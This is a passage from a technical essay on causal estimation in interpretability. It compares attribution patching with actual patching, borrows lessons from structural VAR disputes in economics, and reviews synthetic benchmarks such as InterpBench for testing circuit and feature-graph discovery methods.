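Gating causes a different problem. The MLPs in Gemma and Qwen models multiply a gate by a value. If the gate is 2 and the value is 3, the output is 6. Setting either to zero lowers the output by 6, and the gradient estimates this correctly. Setting both to zero also lowers it by 6, but adding the separate effects gives 12. If the value averages zero across prompts and is independent of the gate, the population coefficient from regressing the output on the gate is zero, even if the gate affects the output on nearly every prompt.

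Normalization rescales a vector to a standard length. Suppose a component contributes 2 in one direction and everything else contributes 1 at right angles to it. After rescaling to length 1, the entry in the component's direction is 0.89. Ablating the component reduces this entry to 0, but the gradient estimate gives a fall of only 0.18.

*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) tested whether normalization causes much of the error in gradient estimates by fine-tuning GPT-2 Small to work without it. Gradient estimates for the residual stream matched the results of actual patching no better than before, so other nonlinearities probably matter more, at least in that model.

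### Gradient estimates compared with actual patching

Attribution patching estimates the effect of a patch by multiplying the gradient by the change in activation that the patch would make. A single backward pass gives estimates for every component, whereas actual patching needs a separate run for each.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, compared the two on 14 combinations of model and task, with models of up to 9 billion parameters. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error was between 7% and 69% of the range of true effects. It was above 40% on all five factual-recall tasks.

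The rankings were more accurate. On the GPT-2 task of working out which person receives something, attribution patching found 95% of the 20 most important attention heads. One that it missed, a head that detects repeated names, ranks 7th by actual patching but 27th by the gradient estimate, which understates its effect by a factor of 4.4. So gradients are good for drawing up a shortlist, but poor for estimating the size of each causal effect.

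Zhang and Wang trace most of the error to how the rest of the network responds to the patch. Curvature at the component itself was almost uncorrelated with the curvature that mattered, and correcting for it made the estimates much worse. They instead compute the curvature of the final output along the direction of the patch. For a patch of size d, the corrected estimate is

(gradient × d) + ½ (curvature × d²)

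If the output is x² and a patch changes x from 1 to 0, the gradient estimate of the change in output is −2 and the second-order term is +1. Their sum, −1, is the exact change.

They also divide the size of the second term by the size of the first to get a reliability score, which is 0.5 here. A high score suggests that the linear estimate may be inaccurate. In the attention example the score is 1.9, well above their suggested threshold of 0.3. On Pythia-410M, this threshold flagged 89% of the components with errors above 50%, but nearly two-thirds of the components it flagged were false alarms.

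The correction helps unevenly. With five small steps instead of one large one, it cut the error on the names task in Llama-3.1-8B from 20% to 4%. On factual recall in Gemma-2-9B, the error fell only from 61% to 57%.

The score can also miss errors caused by thresholds, which matters for feature graphs. Suppose a later feature equals max(0, x − 1), and a patch takes x from 2 to 0. The gradient estimate is −2 and the true effect is −1, but the curvature at x = 2 is zero, so the score is zero too. Zhang and Wang's theory assumes smooth functions, but many SAE encoders have sharp thresholds like this one.

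Averaging over many prompts may not remove the errors. When the output is x² and the patch sets x to 0, the gradient estimate is −2x² and the true effect is −x², so the estimate is twice the true effect on every prompt. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found similar patterns in real models, where many errors on a single prompt had the same sign and a component's error tended to recur from prompt to prompt.

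This regularity allows corrections that take little compute. One correction, tested on Gemma-2-9B, patches 256 neurons per layer, uses a representative sample of these to find the median error, and shifts all the other estimates by that amount. This gave an average error 17% to 26% lower than using the same computing time to patch only the neurons with the largest estimates.

Estimates of average effects over many prompts can be corrected by learning each attention head's typical error from separate prompts. This correction cut the error by 75% to 79% on factual completion in two Qwen models, but raised it by 52% on the names task in one of them. A correction learned on one task therefore needs to be checked before it is used on another.

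A gradient method validated on one model may not work on another, even a similar one. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared gradient estimates with patching effects in two models that control robots from images and written instructions. The correlation was 0.95 in GR00T N1.7 but only 0.09 in π0.5. For changes to direction words in π0.5, the gradient estimate was strongly positive while the true effect was negative.

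### Varying the push and comparing prompts

A researcher can detect much of this nonlinearity by changing the input by equal amounts in opposite directions. Half the difference between the two effects is the part that reverses with the direction of the change, as a linear effect would, and half their sum is the part that stays the same. For x² at x = 1, adding 1 to x changes the output by 3, and subtracting 1 changes it by −1. Half the difference is 2, which matches the gradient, and half the sum is 1, which comes from the curvature.

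Small pushes can miss a threshold. With max(0, x − 1) at x = 2, pushes of +1 and −1 change the output by +1 and −1, which looks linear, but a push of −2 also changes it by only −1. The pushes should therefore include one as large as the full ablation, along with sizes that the feature reaches in ordinary text.

If the researcher reports a regression coefficient, she should also show which input values it weights most heavily. When she makes the pushes herself, she can set these weights by choosing the sizes of the pushes. Pushes of 0 or d, chosen at random, give the average effect per unit between those two points. Normally distributed pushes give more weight to small changes around the starting value. The earlier feature with strengths of 0, 1 and 10 would need separate estimates for the step from 0 to 1 and the range from 1 to 10.

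Comparing effects across prompts is just as important, because an average can hide effects that cancel or that occur only in some kinds of text. *State-Dependent Local Projections and Vector Autoregressions* (2026) notes that in a nonlinear economy the response to a shock depends on past shocks, the starting level, and the sign and size of the change. A language-model researcher can repeat the same pushes on every prompt and report the spread of effects alongside the average, including the share of prompts on which the effect has the opposite sign from the average.

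## Testing estimators on systems whose structure is known

Researchers can rarely tell from real data whether an estimator has correctly handled a hidden cause or a nonlinear effect, because nobody knows the correct answer. Economists therefore often simulate an economy in which they know every effect. They generate artificial data sets about as long as real ones, run an estimator on each, and compare the estimates with the truth. Canova and Pina used this method to study false causal orders, and Wolf used it to study shocks that are mistaken for others. The results depend on which economy the researcher simulates, which led to a dispute in 2005 about whether SVARs work at all.

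### The dispute over hours worked

Economists disagreed about whether people work more or fewer hours after technology improves. Simple models with flexible prices predict more hours, while some models with sticky wages and prices predict fewer at first. To find out, economists had used a long-run restriction, an assumption about a shock's eventual effect. Here they assumed that only technology shocks change labour productivity permanently. Under this assumption, a tax change may move productivity for years, but its effect must eventually fade to zero.

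Chari, Kehoe and McGrattan simulated a flexible-price economy and argued that SVARs gave misleading estimates of how hours worked respond to a technology shock. Christiano, Eichenbaum and Vigfusson repeated the exercise with the same parameter values in *Assessing Structural VARs*. They generated 1,000 data sets of 180 quarters and fitted an SVAR with four lags to each. A typical technology shock immediately raised hours by 0.3% in the simulated economy, but the average estimate was 0.97%.

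The error comes from adding up lags. In an SVAR, the long-run effects of the shocks are

(I − A_1 − … − A_p)⁻¹ H

so the restriction applies to H only through the sum of the lag matrices. With one variable whose lag coefficients sum to 0.9, the responses to a one-unit shock add up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. If an economist estimates the sum as 0.8, they add up to only 5. The simulated economy implies infinitely many lags, most of them tiny, and a four-lag model leaves out all but the first four. In one entry of the matrices, the true sum was six times the sum of the first four lags. When Christiano and colleagues gave the estimator the true sum, the bias disappeared.

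The two teams judged this error by different standards. Chari, Kehoe and McGrattan asked what a four-lag model would estimate with unlimited data, and by that standard it fails. Christiano and colleagues asked whether an economist with 180 quarters of data would draw a false conclusion. The estimates varied so much between data sets that one common type of 95% confidence interval still contained the true response nearly 95% of the time. Another type, two standard errors either side of the estimate, contained it in somewhat more than 70% of data sets.

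Christiano and colleagues also objected to the simulated economy. Chari, Kehoe and McGrattan had fitted it to American data but had fixed the amount of measurement error in advance. Estimating that amount from the data greatly improved the fit. The test statistics against two drafts of the original model were 428 and 6,266, and the 5% critical value is about 9.5. The bias almost disappeared in the better-fitting version. This is a strong argument against the original parameter values, though it doesn't show that the better-fitting model resembles the real economy.

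Recursive orderings did much better. In a version of the economy where people choose their hours before they learn about the technology shock, the estimates had almost no bias, and the intervals contained the true value about 90% of the time. But this economy was built to satisfy the ordering, so the simulation only tests how well the effects can be estimated when the identifying assumption is true. Canova and Pina tested what happens when it is false.

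The stricter standard of Chari, Kehoe and McGrattan usually applies to language models. With tens of millions of tokens, confidence intervals would be too narrow to protect a researcher from a biased estimate. Christiano and colleagues reply that an economist with more data would add more lags. Song and colleagues had 50 million tokens and stopped at 20 lags, which may be enough to estimate the effect of one word on the next few but not an effect summed over a whole document.

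### Six estimators on the same artificial economy

Herwartz, Lange and Maxand (2019), in *Statistical identification in SVARs*, compared six estimators on a simulated economy with output, inflation and an interest rate. They varied the distribution of the shocks, how their variances changed and the sample length, and simulated 500 data sets in each of the 60 resulting settings. One estimator used sign restrictions, two used changes in variance, and three relied on the shocks being independent and non-normal. Two of these three assumed no particular distribution, and one of those two minimised distance covariance, a general measure of dependence.

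| Simulated data | Estimator with the smallest error |
|---|---|
| Normal shocks, constant variances, small samples | Sign restrictions |
| Heavy-tailed t shocks, constant variances, more than 200 periods | Maximum likelihood with t shocks |
| Variances that jump halfway through | The method built for a jump |
| Variances that rise and fall with recent shocks, larger samples | The method built for that pattern |
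| Average over all settings | Distance covariance |

The error under sign restrictions was the same with 100 periods as with 1,000. Herwartz and colleagues had imposed only correct signs, so the true H satisfied them. The error arose because they used the median of all the models that satisfied the signs as the estimate, and more data does not move that median to the truth. The two variance methods failed when the variances were constant or changed in a way the methods were not designed for.

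The ranking also depended on how Herwartz and colleagues scored the estimates. When the variances jumped, the method built for a jump had the smallest error, but the independence methods found the correct pattern of signs more often. One shock's variance rose from 1 to 9, averaging 5 over the sample. A method that sets this average to 1 overstates the shock's effects in the first half of the sample by a factor of √5, or about 2.2, without changing their signs.

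The comparison supports distance covariance as a general choice when the behavior of the variances is unknown, provided the shocks are not normally distributed. But every simulated economy had as many shocks as recorded variables, so no cause was missing. The simulations also had no common factor multiplying all the shocks, which can leave non-Gaussian methods with no information about direction.

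### Training a transformer to contain a known circuit

For language models, the counterpart of a simulated economy is a transformer with a known circuit. A tool called Tracr can build one by compiling a short program into transformer weights that carry out its steps, but most of those weights are zero, which makes the result very unlike a trained network. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) instead provides 86 small transformers trained to follow known circuits. Of these circuits, 85 come from Tracr programs and one is adapted from the published GPT-2 circuit for working out which person receives something.

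The training relies on swapping activations between runs. For example, a program might count the letter x in a text and then answer whether the count is above two. If it runs on one text with one x and another with four, copying the count from the second run into the first changes the first answer from no to yes. Gupta and colleagues assign each step of the program to a component of the transformer, swap that component's activations in the same way, and train the transformer to give the program's answer.

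This is not enough, because components outside the circuit may also contribute to the output. Gupta and colleagues therefore also swapped activations in those components and penalized any change in the output. A third part of the loss rewarded correct answers in ordinary runs. They trained the 16 main models until each passed every swap test on the validation data, inside and outside the circuit.

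Components outside the circuit can still add a constant to the output. Swapping in such a component's activation from another text changes nothing, but setting the activation to zero removes the constant and can change the answer. Gupta and colleagues found such effects and acknowledge that the circuits may not be entirely true. The circuits are therefore a very good ground truth for swaps on the training task, but a weaker one for zero ablation or unfamiliar inputs.

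Gupta and colleagues used the 16 models to compare five methods of finding circuits. ACDC, which removes edges one at a time and checks the output, did clearly better than a method that learns which components to keep. It was not statistically distinguishable from EAP-ig, the refined gradient method that Yin and colleagues later compared with CircuitLasso. They conclude that ACDC and EAP-ig are equally good, but failing to find a difference in 16 models doesn't establish that.

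### What the error counts leave out

In general causal discovery, structural Hamming distance counts missed, false and reversed edges, but reversals can't occur when a method takes its directions from the order of computation. If a circuit has three edges, a method that reports none and a method that finds all three but adds three false ones both have a distance of 3. The second would be far more useful to someone who plans to check each reported edge by patching.

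Gupta and colleagues used a different score, the chance that a randomly chosen true edge ranks above a randomly chosen absent one. This score can make an estimator look better than it is when true edges are rare. With five true edges among 1,000 possible ones, a score of 0.99 still means the average true edge ranks below about ten absent ones.

The number of true edges in a circuit depends on how a researcher writes it down. The 16 circuits on which Yin and colleagues tested CircuitLasso have about three edges each. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps every outgoing connection of each component, because copying only the listed edges can leave out part of what the component does. The ten large InterpBench circuits it uses have between 72 and 587 edges each in this form, so error counts from the two versions are not comparable.

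Success on InterpBench may not carry over to a large trained model. The transformer for the person-naming task has six layers and vectors of 64 numbers, compared with 12 layers and 768 numbers in GPT-2 Small. Each model performs one task, so there is little reason for features to overlap, which is why Gupta and colleagues did not test SAEs. The penalty on components outside the circuit also discourages backup paths like those in GPT-2, so a method that gives wrong results when a model self-repairs may still look reliable on InterpBench.

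A method's failure on test models may not carry over to other networks either. Gupta and colleagues call InterpBench a worst case, meaning that a method that fails on its models will not work on large ones. But they also found that the models have very small gradients, possibly because they were trained to perfect scores, and suggest this as a reason simple gradient methods did badly. Those methods could do better on an ordinary network.

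### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

Newer benchmarks use larger models, but researchers usually don't know the true circuit of a large model. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) compared methods on four tasks and five models. Methods based on attribution or on learning which edges to keep found the best circuits. A separate test measured how well methods locate a variable that the task depends on, and there SAE features were no better than the model's raw neurons. The nodes in a feature graph may therefore not match the variables that the network computes with.

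When the true circuit is unknown, researchers commonly score a proposed circuit by its faithfulness, which they test by replacing everything outside the circuit and checking whether the model's output stays the same. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a competition on *MIB* that scored entries by the area under the faithfulness curve across circuits of different sizes. Entries that combined several methods or removed components with unstable effects were among the most effective.

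Geng and colleagues show that faithfulness scores can rank the worse of two circuits higher. They compared circuits of equal size and defined the better one as the one that more often reproduced the full model's answers on new prompts. Across four discovery methods and four tasks in pretrained language models, the usual faithfulness score ranked the worse circuit higher in 13% to 24% of pairs. They also generated circuits by swapping randomly chosen parts of known circuits for parts outside them. For these circuits, on a task about completing a range of years, the score misranked 4.4% of pairs when the replacement activations came from other prompts and 53.4% when they were zeros.

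They attribute part of this to the replacement, since the components that remain in the circuit receive inputs they would not normally get. Restoring some of the original inputs reversed 96 of 100 selected errors, which is good evidence for this explanation. But their standard for a better circuit also relies on replaced activations, so it measures how well a circuit works in isolation, not whether its edges are correct.

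For features, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) generate large artificial data sets in *SynthSAEBench*, where every feature is known, as is when it is active. The features overlap, correlate and form hierarchies, as they seem to in language models. On these data, one kind of SAE improved its reconstruction without learning the true features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), two SAEs explained 90% and 89% of the variance, but their features had average similarities of 0.64 and 0.49 to the true ones. A feature graph built on the second SAE would have much less accurate nodes than one built on the first, and the difference would not show in the reconstruction error.

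### When variances reveal the causal order

Simulated data can also make a method look good by accident. In 2021 Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald pointed out that variances in simulated causal systems tend to grow along the causal order. In a chain where each variable equals the previous one plus independent noise of variance 1, the first variable has variance 1, the second 2 and the third 3, so sorting the variables by variance recovers the causal order.

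They tested a deliberately simple method that sorts variables by variance and regresses each on the ones before it. On common simulated benchmarks, it did about as well as popular methods that fit a whole graph by minimising squared error with a penalty on loops. When they rescaled every variable to variance 1, the popular methods performed much worse. Meherab and colleagues used the same general approach as the popular methods for their concept graphs, where a change of units could reverse an arrow.

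Ng, Huang and Zhang replied in 2023 with counterexamples in which sorted variances do not explain the results. Another possible explanation is that many of the methods assume equal noise variances. In the chain, rescaling hides the order, but it also breaks that assumption by changing the noise variances from 1, 1 and 1 to 1, 1/2 and 1/3.

Rescaling the variables still leaves a clue to their causal order. In 2023 Reisach and colleagues showed that the share of a variable's variance that the other variables can predict also tends to rise along the causal order. Changing units does not affect this share. In a chain of ten variables, it rises from 0.5 for the first to 0.94 for the ninth, then falls to 0.9 for the last. In 2024 Ormaniec and colleagues proposed rescaling each variable while generating the data, before it affects the next one, which weakens both clues.

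Feature scales could create the same illusion. Each transformer layer adds its output to the residual stream, so if these additions are roughly uncorrelated, variance grows with depth. Sorting features by variance would then recover the order of the layers, which researchers already know, and a method that relied on scale could appear to have discovered causal directions.

Within a layer, differences in scale could produce false arrows. In the earlier legal example, "appeal" is active on 0.5% of tokens and "court" on 2%. If both have strength 1 when active, their variances are about 0.005 and 0.020, so sorting by variance puts "appeal" first. The non-Gaussian method also drew an arrow from "appeal" to "court", so the two methods would agree on the direction, but only because "appeal" is rarer.

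### A test with three switches

None of these benchmarks is designed to separate the main failures that matter for feature graphs. A small system can do so. Let the e terms be independent noise with equal variances, and let

a = e_a

f = a + e_f

g = a + e_g

r = −c f + e_r

h = f + r + e_h

Put a in layer 1, f in layer 2, g and r in layer 3, and h in layer 4. Feature f acts on h but not on g. The researcher starts with c = 0 and every variable recorded, then turns on one switch at a time:

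1. **Omitted parent.** Remove a from the recorded data.
2. **Shared scale.** Make each noise term a normal variable multiplied by 1 or 3 with equal chance. With the switch off, each term has its own independent multiplier. With it on, all terms share one. The distribution of each term is the same in both cases, so only the dependence between them changes.
3. **Compensating path.** Set c to 0.7, so that r cancels most of f's effect on h.

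With unlimited data, three types of estimator should give these results. In the patching column, an effect counts if shifting f by one unit changes the other variable by at least 0.5.

| Setting | Regression in layer order | Non-Gaussian method without the layer order | Patching f |
|---|---|---|---|
| All switches off | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Omitted parent | False arrow of 0.5 from f to g | At least one false arrow | Correct |
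| Shared scale | Correct | Direction undetermined | Correct |
| Compensating path | Correct | Correct | Misses f to h, which changes by only 0.3 |

When a is missing from the data, no method can report its arrows, so they should not count as missed. Patching measures total effects, so it can show that changing a changes h through f, even though there is no direct arrow between a and h. The answer key should therefore list direct arrows and total effects separately, and each method should be scored on the one it estimates.

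One copy of the system has too few arrows for reliable error counts. Fifty copies with randomly chosen weights give 200 true arrows, or 250 with the compensating path. The researcher should also choose the units of every variable at random and include two simple baselines, a graph with no arrows and a graph based on sorting the variables by variance. Each method should keep the threshold it had with the switches off.

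The next step is to train a transformer to contain the system, using the method of Gupta and colleagues, with the noise terms as numbers in the input. The penalty on components outside the circuit keeps out compensating paths that the researcher did not build. *CircuitKIT* (2026) provides thirteen circuit-discovery algorithms in one library, and a researcher could run the economists' estimators on the same models.

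The last step is to replace the known variables with SAE features, so that any additional errors come from the dictionary. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses controls that are useful here, including a perfect dictionary made from the true features and damaged ones with random weights or a shuffled decoder. If an estimator's graph is no better with the perfect dictionary than with a shuffled one, its errors do not come mainly from the features.

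For every estimator and switch, the results should give missed arrows as a share of true arrows and false arrows as a share of absent ones. Suppose patching misses 45 of the 50 arrows from f to h when the compensating path is on and produces no false ones. A researcher could trust the arrows that patching finds in a similar network, but should measure direct effects before concluding that an arrow is absent.
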